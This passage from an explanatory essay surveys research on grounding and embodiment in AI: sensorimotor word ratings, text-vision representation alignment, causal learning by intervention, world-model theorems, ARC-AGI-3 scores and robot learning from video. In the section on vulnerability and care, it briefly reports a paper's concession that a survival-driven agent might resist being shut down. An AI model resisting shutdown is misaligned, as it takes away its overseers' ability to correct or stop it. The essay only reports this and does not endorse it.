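Much of this argument follows from the definitions. Harnad's grounding requires sensing and moving among physical objects, while Ma and Narayanan accept any consistent reality outside the symbols, including a file system. They also set physical intuition aside, arguing that an agent can be intelligent in a digital world without it. That may be true, but it leaves open how well a disembodied system could understand the physical world. They think a system could learn physical intuition from recordings, given enough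 data and computing, but concede that a body might be the only practical way to get it.

Ma and Narayanan take no side on whether text alone can provide grounding. If it can, as some philosophers they cite believe, a system trained only on text could meet their requirement.

### How models rate words

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, suggested settling part of the dispute by measurement. If the concepts in a text-only model do not measurably differ from those in a model with senses, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to them. If they do differ, data from people should eventually show which model is closer to the human mind.

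The largest comparison of this kind is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is, aren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six are sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five are motor, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand and arm. The researchers gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the human raters, ran each model four times, and compared its ratings with people's.

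People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the team used the level of agreement between people as the standard. The table shows the number of features on which the team found no sign that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Trained on | Non-sensory features | Sensory features | Motor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
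| PaLM | text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The text-only models did not reach the human standard on any of the sensory or motor features. In a second test, Xu and colleagues compared how the models and people placed words relative to one another, for instance whether pasta was closer to noodles than to roses. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, matched people only slightly less closely on the sensory features than on the non-sensory ones, but far less closely on the motor features. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe their movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

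They also argue that training on images helped. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to vision, and how closely a feature relates to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in improvement. In an early version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues' *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how much we experience something by sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy it is to picture. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, the relation with vision accounts for only 26% of the variation.

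But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and the results for taste suggest that the other differences matter. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people fell 2.79 standard deviations short of people's agreement with each other. GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short, although pictures have no flavour. Gemini, which was also trained on images, fell 5.03 short. So a model can learn which foods people taste strongly without tasting anything, and training on images doesn't guarantee that it will.

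These ratings measure structure, because Xu and colleagues asked the models what human beings think. Somebody with no sense of smell could answer well by knowing that people sniff flowers and not staplers. A low score shows that a model lacks some knowledge of human experience, but a high score doesn't show that it has the experience. Chalmers distinguishes "b-understanding", behaving as if one understands, from "e-understanding", experiencing as if one does. Xu and colleagues tested only b-understanding.

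The missing structure may also be easy to add. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training them further on some of the human ratings. If a modest number of labelled examples is enough to do this, the models had probably already learned most of what they needed from the original text.

Newer models still do badly when they have to bring up such features unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two experiments in which people list whatever properties an abstract word such as "justice" brings to mind. People mention sensations, feelings and social situations. None of the 21 models tested had a correlation above 0.37 with people's lists, while the human benchmark was above 0.9. The models came closer when asked for explicit ratings, and one family of models had internal features related to sensation and emotion.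 So these models seem to have some of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. The 21 include frontier systems, which now generally train on images, so a lack of pictures is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What reading contributes to seeing

Researchers have also looked for structure inside the networks. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that text-trained models' internal codes for colour words partly preserve the similarities and differences people perceive between colours. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later recovered the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity, and Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the pieces on an Othello board from a network that had seen only lists of moves. The last two teams trained a small program, called a probe, on labelled examples such as cities with their true coordinates. The structure was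 in the network, but the researchers' labels connected it to actual places and board positions.

A more practical test is whether learning from text helps a system that later receives pictures. Developers often build such systems by first training a network on text and then attaching a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. They then train the combined system on pictures with accompanying text.

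*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), from a team that includes researchers at Meta, describes more than 100 controlled experiments on these stages, with models of five sizes and many mixtures of text. The team found that training on text contributes to two separable visual abilities. The ability to reason about what is in a picture comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and keeps growing as the model trains on more of them. Perception comes from a broad range of text and depends more on the vision encoder than reasoning does.

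Code and mathematics rarely describe what things look like, so what they contribute to vision must be general, structural knowledge, such as how to keep track of several objects and the relations between them. The system can apply this knowledge to pictures only after it has learned, in the second stage, which pictures go with which words.

Adding images to a language model's training doesn't seem to improve its reasoning about text very much. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised exams with and without its training on images, and Chalmers notes that the two versions usually got the same or very similar scores. He infers that a text-only model with the same information, including descriptions of the pictures, should do about as well. He even suggests that processing an image file written out as text might count as a kind of sensing, since the model receives a sequence of numbers whether the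 input is an image or text.

### Matching words to pictures without a dictionary

If text and pictures lead to the same structure, a system might be able to match them without labelled pictures. Suppose a text model puts "cat" and "dog" 1 unit apart, "dog" and "lorry" 4 apart, and "cat" and "lorry" 5 apart. A vision model has sorted photographs into three unnamed groups, P, Q and R. P and Q are 4 apart, Q and R are 1 apart, and P and R are 5 apart. Only one matching fits, with P as lorries, Q as dogs and R as cats, so structure alone is enough here to determine which group each word refers to. If cats and dogs were equally far from lorries, swapping them would fit equally well, and the system could not tell which group was which.

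Similarly, given enough text in each of two languages, a model can learn to translate between them without seeing any translated sentences. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did the same for embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. Their method translates one model's embeddings into another's through a shared space. It has no matched pairs to learn from, so it is trained to meet two other requirements. An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started, and a second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), translates with simple linear maps.

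This is good evidence that models trained separately on text arrive at similar structure. But both models learned from human writing, so it doesn't show that structure learned from text would match structure learned from vision.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same internal representation of the world, and that stronger models are closer to it. They tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten most similar captions. The score was the share of picture-caption pairs that appeared on both lists.

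Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, the two lists shared an average of 1.35 items out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million, they shared 0.08, which is still far above chance. But in collections of a million or more, the lists from two vision models or two language models still shared between 3.5 and 6.2 items out of ten.

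In a small collection, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large one, the vision model can find a car facing the same way, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they differ. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement hardly changed with the collection's size. Text and vision models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

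Missing details in the captions explain only part of the gap. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Even with longer captions, the two kinds of model agreed on how to rank all pairs of items by similarity only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other.

However, a language model may arrange objects differently without lacking knowledge about them. If it groups cars by make, it may still have learned which way each one faces, and this kind of test would miss that.

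Researchers also disagree about whether language models keep getting closer to vision models as they get stronger. Koepke and colleagues, measuring strength by reasoning tests, found that the trend levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. But it also finds that text and vision models agree much less than models of the same kind do.

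Despite this gap, a few paired examples may be enough to connect a text model's concepts to pictures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a 2026 paper, compares models by what their internal states cause them to output. In a language model, each word has a direction in the model's internal activity that most increases the chance of producing that word. The paper takes these directions from a language model and a vision model, and uses some of the words to find a single rotation that lines up the two sets. The same rotation approximately lines up the directions for the remaining words.

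They also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to another model's representation of one region of a picture. That model, which handles both images and text, then reported a different object in that region only. Developers usually build such models around a network already trained on text, so the match is less surprising than it would be with a network trained only on pictures. Still, the result is close to what Harnad proposed for the zebra, because the researchers connected some words to pictures and the structure learned from text connected the others.

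## What does acting on the world teach that watching it does not?

A system that can match the word "lamp" to pictures of lamps may still be unable to identify what turns a lamp on. Even thousands of pictures of lamps next to buttons might not show which button controls which lamp, but someone who can press the buttons may find out in a minute.

### A button and a lamp

Suppose a camera takes occasional snapshots of a room with a button and a lamp. The button is down in half of the snapshots, and the lamp is lit in half. In 90% of all the snapshots, either the button is down and the lamp is lit, or the button is up and the lamp is dark. Suppose also that no third factor influences both. Then either the button controls the lamp, or the lamp controls the button, perhaps through a light-sensitive motor that pulls the button down.

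If the button is the cause, it is down half the time and the lamp then lights with probability 0.9, so the button is down and the lamp is lit in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of snapshots. If the lamp is the cause, it is lit half the time and the button then goes down with probability 0.9, which also gives 45%. Under either hypothesis, the button is up and the lamp is off in another 45%, and each kind of mismatch makes up 5%. More snapshots therefore can't change the odds between the two hypotheses, just as more readings from the buoy couldn't reveal the angle of its instrument.

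Now the learner walks in and presses the button. If the button is the cause, the lamp lights with probability 0.9. If the lamp is the cause, the learner's finger has only overridden the motor, and the lamp is lit half the time, as before. Suppose the learner presses the button five times, well apart, and finds the lamp lit each time. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, under the first hypothesis and 0.5⁵, or 0.031, under the second. The odds are now about 19 to 1 that the button causes the lamp. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.8 and each failure divides them by 5, so four successes and one failure would leave the odds at only about 2 to 1.

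This works because the lamp has no influence on when the learner presses. If the learner pressed only after seeing the lamp come on, a result of five out of five would prove nothing. Experimenters often toss a coin to decide when to act, which rules out any such influence.

If there might be a third factor after all, such as a hidden timer that drives both, pressing the button is not enough. The learner also has to switch the lamp on by hand and watch the button:

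| What is going on | Agreement when watching | Lamp lit after pressing the button | Button down after lighting the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button causes lamp | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Lamp causes button | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Timer drives both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A video might help more than snapshots, because it could show the button moving before the lamp lights. But a timer that moves the button and lights the lamp a moment later could produce the same video.

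### Two kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment that tried to separate acting from watching in ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit carousel. One kitten walked around and, through a mechanical link, pulled the other along in a small carriage, so the two had much the same view. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve trials. The passengers chose the two sides about equally often.

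Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes several follow-ups. In one, each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. Since each kitten could pass the test with one eye, the ride had not made it generally timid or clumsy.

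Held's team found something similar in people who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those pushed in a wheelchair did not, and neither did even those who drove the wheelchair themselves. The team took this to mean that the feedback has to come from the same behaviour that needs correcting, in this case walking.

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Some found that people adapted just as well when somebody else moved them, or without moving at all. The kitten study was especially hard to replicate. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passengers had paid less attention, so they gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing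 to hold their attention did not. Attention could also explain the one-eye result, if a kitten was bored whenever it rode. According to Bermejo and colleagues, most researchers thought by the 1970s that moving oneself makes this kind of learning easier but isn't essential.

It's also unclear what the passenger kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports the suggestion that they saw exactly what the walkers saw, but had not yet learned to connect it to muscle commands. On that reading, their vision was fine but they lacked an action model. Their leg movements had no effect on the view, so the view contained no information about what their legs could do.

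The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Bermejo and colleagues add that "active" and "passive" are matters of degree. An animal can start a movement, control it or just monitor it, and even Walk's toy-car kittens could turn their heads.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Theorists have taken the opposite approach. They assume that an agent performs well and work out what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, after seeing part of its environment. Somebody then changes the environment, and the agent knows what changed but cannot retrain. The theorem assumes that the agent still does nearly as well as possible after any of a large family of changes, which includes setting any variable to a fixed value and choosing at random between such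 changes.

A bet on the lamp shows how the proof works. An agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses whether the lamp is lit. It knows that somebody has either removed the bulb, with probability q, or pressed the button. If the button causes the lamp to light, the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 × (1 − q). A perfect agent therefore bets on "lit" until q reaches 4/9, or about 44%, and on "dark" after that. Anyone who sees the value of q at which it switches can calculate that pressing the button lights the lamp with probability 0.5 / (1 − 4/9) = 0.9. If the button had no effect, the agent would prefer "dark" as soon as q was above zero.

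Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all problems of this kind, a perfect agent's decisions determine the whole causal structure behind its score, including causes the agent never observes. An imperfect agent's decisions determine it only approximately. If the betting agent's average winnings may be up to five cents below the best possible, its switching point narrows the lamp's probability to between 86% and 95%, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions for any goal that involves the same variables.

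A learner can't tell from snapshots whether the button lights the lamp. The theorem therefore implies that no method of training on snapshots alone can guarantee good bets after somebody interferes, unless the designer adds an assumption about the cause. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To keep making good decisions without trying things at random, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce their symptoms.

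### Goals that take many steps

A second result concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that agents that can pursue long goals need an internal model of the world. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that a machine that keeps sensing and acting needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. The proof applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see all of them and can get from any state to any other. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the rules never change.

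The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. It must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, then an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

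The observer does this by offering the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the agent might have to commit to the lamp lighting either more than 85 times in 100 presses, or 85 times or fewer. Its choice shows which is more likely, and repeating the question with other numbers narrows down the probability. Suppose P is 0.9 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The estimate is then within 14 percentage points of the truth with goals of 11 steps, within 4.5 points with 101 steps, and within 1.4 points with 1,001 steps.

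Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. But they also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be perfect at its task while its choices contain no information about these probabilities.

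According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and even policies that contain a model only implicitly. The theorem covers only the last kind. It proves that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The model may also leave out some causes. Suppose the agent can throw a master switch, and the button and lamp both settle before it looks again. It can achieve any goal in that room if it knows how often each combination of button and lamp states follows. It needs to know which of the two drives the other only if somebody might cut the wire between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

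Neither theorem is evidence that a machine needs a body. The agent in the 2024 theorem doesn't affect its environment, so a program that only places bets can meet the conditions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later extension of that theorem to agents whose decisions do have effects. The agent in the 2025 theorem acts, but its actions could be moves in a board game. It also sees the complete state of its world, which no robot's camera provides. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents with a limited view.

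The theorems also apply no matter how the agent got its knowledge. It might have experimented, or a designer might have written the knowledge in. In their tests, Richens and colleagues trained the agents on records of random actions.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A learner that only watches can still benefit when somebody else acts. Suppose that one week the button in the locked room is down 80% of the time instead of 50%, and the wiring has not changed. If the button controls the lamp, the lamp will be lit 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. If the lamp controls the button, the lamp might still be lit 50% of the time, because people are moving the button by hand, or 87.5% of the time, because something has changed the lamp and the button is following it. A learner watching through the camera can tell these cases apart by how often the lamp is lit.

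Text and video are full of such interventions. People write down what happened when they added salt or turned off the router, and film themselves doing it. A reader who trusts a report of five presses and five lit lamps can also move to odds of 19 to 1. But the reader has to know how the reporter chose what to write. If people post only about the presses that worked, the reader would see a report of five successes under either hypothesis, and the odds shouldn't move.

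A learner can also pick up a method from records of this kind. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert that worked with five variables, A to E. The links between the variables changed in every round. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one particular variable as large as possible. During training, the network only learned to predict the expert's next action and never acted itself.

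In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The team then let the network act for itself in rounds where D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran the experiments, found the new link and used it, and its score was close to the best possible. A network that had memorised facts about the variables would have ignored D. The network's choices also matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched any of the simpler rules the researchers tested, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or following correlations.

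In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that round. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few worked examples of experiments, with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases.

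So a system can learn how to experiment without doing any experiments. It still has to experiment when it meets something new, and the team found that the network could not succeed at that stage by observation alone. The setting also left out much of the difficulty of real sensing. Each variable had its own fixed input and action, and the training data included the expert's exact actions. A video of a hand near a button doesn't include the muscle commands that moved the hand, which is a problem for robots trained mainly on video.

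### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of short turn-based computer games that tests whether current AI systems can work out an unfamiliar world by acting in it. The system gets no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, which parts of the picture matter and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the two earlier versions as tests of "passive" intelligence because the system only had to study examples and give an answer.

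The ARC-AGI-3 score rewards using few actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people try each game for the first time, and the second-best of them is the baseline. The score for each level is the ratio of that person's actions to the system's, squared, up to a maximum of 100%. If the person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a system solved 60% of the games. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

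When ARC-AGI-3 was released, people could solve every game, but no leading model reached 1%. The best score was 0.50%, after a rescoring in April. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that passes pictures and moves between the game and the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported that figure on 28 October.

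The 99.9% in that headline comes from a different harness. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. This matters a great deal in a game of discovery, because a player learns little from an experiment if it forgets why it ran it. The same two features raised the score of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported in the summer. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would therefore mix progress in the models with the effect of better memory.

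The higher figure is still a real result. Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they weren't made for the benchmark and are available to every customer, though he concedes that comparisons are harder when each company uses its own. With its reasoning preserved, Astra learned how nearly all of these games work and played them about as efficiently as a good human player.

ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as compact logical statements, in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to track the game and plan its moves. It also needed fewer moves when it reasoned more. On the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%, and the reduction in moves cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000.

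The games rely on some basic knowledge that people share, and the models had been trained on a vast amount of text about games and experiments before they made their first move. They may also have been trained on similar puzzles, because developers have known the format since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way.

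## What does a physical body add beyond data and actions?

An AI system playing ARC-AGI-3 learns by acting, but its actions are only moves in a computer game. It needs no limbs, and nothing in the game can damage it. Anyone who thinks a physical body matters must therefore name something a body provides besides data and the ability to act. People have suggested touch and other senses that cameras don't provide, a physical structure that does part of the work of moving, skills that nobody can put into words, and the risk of damage.

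### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for starting with a body. In papers from around 1990, he based his argument on the timeline of evolution. Life began about 3.5 billion years ago, but humans appeared only in the last few million years and writing in the last 5,000. Brooks inferred that sensing and moving in a changing world are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both.

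He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors without a central plan. In one early robot, the first layer avoided obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and its hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers. The hand didn't need a signal from the arm, so Herbert would also grip and take away a can that a person put between its fingers.

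Progress since then has not followed Brooks's order, in which walking and grasping come before language. Language models learned to write, program and do mathematics before robots could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, though Brooks may still be right about which skills are harder.

### Touch, force and joint position

Suppose a robot lifts a milk carton between two fingers, with enough friction for each finger to support a weight equal to half the force it presses with. A full one-litre carton weighs about 10 newtons, so each finger must press with about 10 newtons. An empty carton needs only about half a newton and might crumple under 10. The two cartons can look identical in a photograph, so the robot can't determine the right force from the picture. A video may contain clues, such as how fast someone lifts the carton, but a person holding it can feel it start to slip and tighten their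 grip within about a tenth of a second.

Sight can partly replace touch and the sense of limb position. In 1971, an illness destroyed both senses below the neck in Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old Englishman, although his muscles still worked. He slowly learned to walk again by watching his limbs and concentrating on every movement, but he fell if the lights went out. His case shows how much effort the sense of limb position normally saves. It doesn't show that someone could learn to walk without ever having had that sense, because Waterman had already been walking for most of his life.

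A machine could also learn from a person's sense of touch. A glove with pressure sensors can record how hard a person squeezes, and a network can train on the recordings. But people have uploaded an enormous amount of video and very little data about force. A robot with the right sensors collects such data whenever it handles something, so a body is a convenient source, but not the only possible one.

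### Machines that walk without a controller

In 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. As the machine tipped forward over one leg, the other swung through like a pendulum and landed in front. Each landing wasted some energy, and gravity replaced it as the machine moved downhill.

This kind of walking can correct its own speed. Suppose each landing removes 25% of the machine's energy of motion, and the slope adds 1 joule during each step. The machine then settles at 4 joules just before each landing, because it loses 1 joule and gets 1 back. If a push raises the energy to 6 joules, it falls to 5.5, 5.1 and 4.8 before the next three landings. If a bump lowers it to 3, it rises to 3.25 and then 3.4. The speed returns to normal without anything measuring it. The machine can't climb, turn or stop, and a big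 enough disturbance still knocks it over.

Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues reported in 2005 that walkers of this kind could cross level ground with small motors. One used about as much energy as a person of the same weight would over the same distance. The researchers estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo needed about sixteen times as much.

McGeer's walker is good evidence that a body can make control easier and more efficient, but the walker has learned nothing about walking. McGeer built the solution into the lengths of its legs and the curve of its feet. A robot with strong enough motors and a good enough model of its own legs could produce the same steps, using more energy and computation.

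### Skills that people can't describe

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that much of what people know is skill, which nobody can turn into a list of facts and rules. He and his brother Stuart later used learning to drive as an example. A beginner changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car, often without noticing, and may be unable to state any rule. A program made from the rules that experts can state would therefore drive like a beginner.

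This was a strong objection to the AI of the time, which relied heavily on such rules. It is weaker against neural networks, which can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Dreyfus recognised this when he updated the book in 1992, but he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body that could get hurt in similar ways.

It may be possible to record a skill that is hard to put into words. A driving instructor who can't explain how to change gear smoothly can do it a hundred times while a machine logs the pedals, the gear lever and the engine speed. Dreyfus's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that a machine can learn such skills from text than to doubt that it can learn them from recordings.

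### Does it matter that a body can break?

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that living things cope with new situations and look after one another because they are exposed to damage and death. Engineers, by contrast, usually try to protect a learning system from damage.

The paper's argument starts from two conditions. The agent is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even how it chooses actions. It must also keep working to avoid drifting into a state from which it can't recover. An agent trying to survive in these conditions has reason to keep its options open. The paper measures this by "empowerment", roughly how much the agent's actions can influence the future. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different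 outcomes the agent can choose between. A robot that can reach 16 places has 4 bits of empowerment. If a broken wheel limits it to two places, it has 1 bit, and if its battery is dead, it has none.

To keep that number high for a long time, the agent needs a model of the world that includes its own body, which AIXI lacks. Other agents can also increase or reduce the agent's options, so it may benefit from keeping them in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this could lead to real care, as the agent comes to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

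Christov-Moore and colleagues draw their evidence from computer simulations. In one, the agents' only goal was to keep their future actions and states varied. Death would end that variety, so they went straight to food when their energy was low and explored when it wasn't. In another study, two agents both had to stay healthy to survive. An agent that could see its partner's condition didn't help its partner unless its own drive included that condition. The researchers see this as support for their idea that care comes from extending the self to include others. But it also means that shared vulnerability wasn't enough to produce care, which depended on what the drive included.

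A program could have stakes of this kind without a physical body. The paper lists ways to simulate them, such as sensors that lose precision with wear, motors that weaken as energy runs out, and memories that decay. It acknowledges that an agent that wants to survive might resist being shut down, but argues that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. None of the simulations it describes tests this claim.

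### Is a body necessary for general intelligence?

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, but perhaps not sufficient. Their paper, based on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, gives two main reasons: every agent that people agree is intelligent has a body, and the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is continuous with our own.

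Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, so we can't tell from the examples alone which of their shared features intelligence requires. Fellous and colleagues also count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings, so a physical body might not be necessary even if their claim is right.

They also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. This resembles the distinction between thinking and "schminking" that Chalmers discussed. If the simulated kind can do everything the actual kind can, no test of ability will show whether the hypothesis is true.

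Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, addresses the problem of having only one example. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence available to study, so a theorist has to separate what any such intelligence would need from what humans happen to have. Bakshi reviews evidence that bodily experience shapes human concepts and decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, for instance, described patients who could still reason logically but made poor decisions after losing the bodily signals that normally guide choice. (Damasio is also a co-author of the paper on vulnerability.)

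Bakshi concludes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". Bakshi keeps a moderate claim that a body provides mental structures that training on language alone can't. The text-only models' poor performance at rating words for movement fits this claim, but it shows only what those models had not learned. The claim also compares a body only with language, and a machine can learn from video too.

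### What robots still have to learn from robots

Robots allow a more direct test, because engineers can train a system on text, pictures and video and then measure how much experience with a robot it still needs.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting an abstract summary of hidden parts of each clip instead of their exact pixels. This taught it a lot about how scenes change, but not what a robot's commands do. The team then froze that network and trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, to predict what the camera would show after each movement.

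A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of hundreds of possible movements and refines the best ones. It makes the most promising movement, looks again and repeats the process. The team tested it on the same type of arm in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. They compared it with Octo, an earlier model trained on more than a million robot recordings.

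| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 65% | 10% |

These results show that a model trained on video can learn a lot from a small amount of robot data. They don't isolate the effect of the video training, because Octo also differs from V-JEPA 2 in how it works. To help with the last two tasks, V-JEPA 2 received pictures of two intermediate stages and a fixed number of steps for each. It took 16 seconds to plan each movement.

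The system had no description of where its camera was, so it had to work out from the picture which way each command would move the arm. When the robot's base was out of view, the picture often wasn't enough to determine this, just as the buoy's readings weren't enough to determine the angle of its instrument. Assran and colleagues tried different camera positions until they found one that worked.

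Many other robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that first learns from text and pictures on the web and then learns to produce movements from recordings of robots. Bakshi points out that this is the reverse of how a child develops. The model gets most of its concept of "cup" or "gently" from words and pictures, and only later learns to control a body.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video of people could teach such a model something new. The researchers, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists, and used software to track their hands. Each task included something missing from the robot data for that task.

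| Task | Shown only in the human video | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

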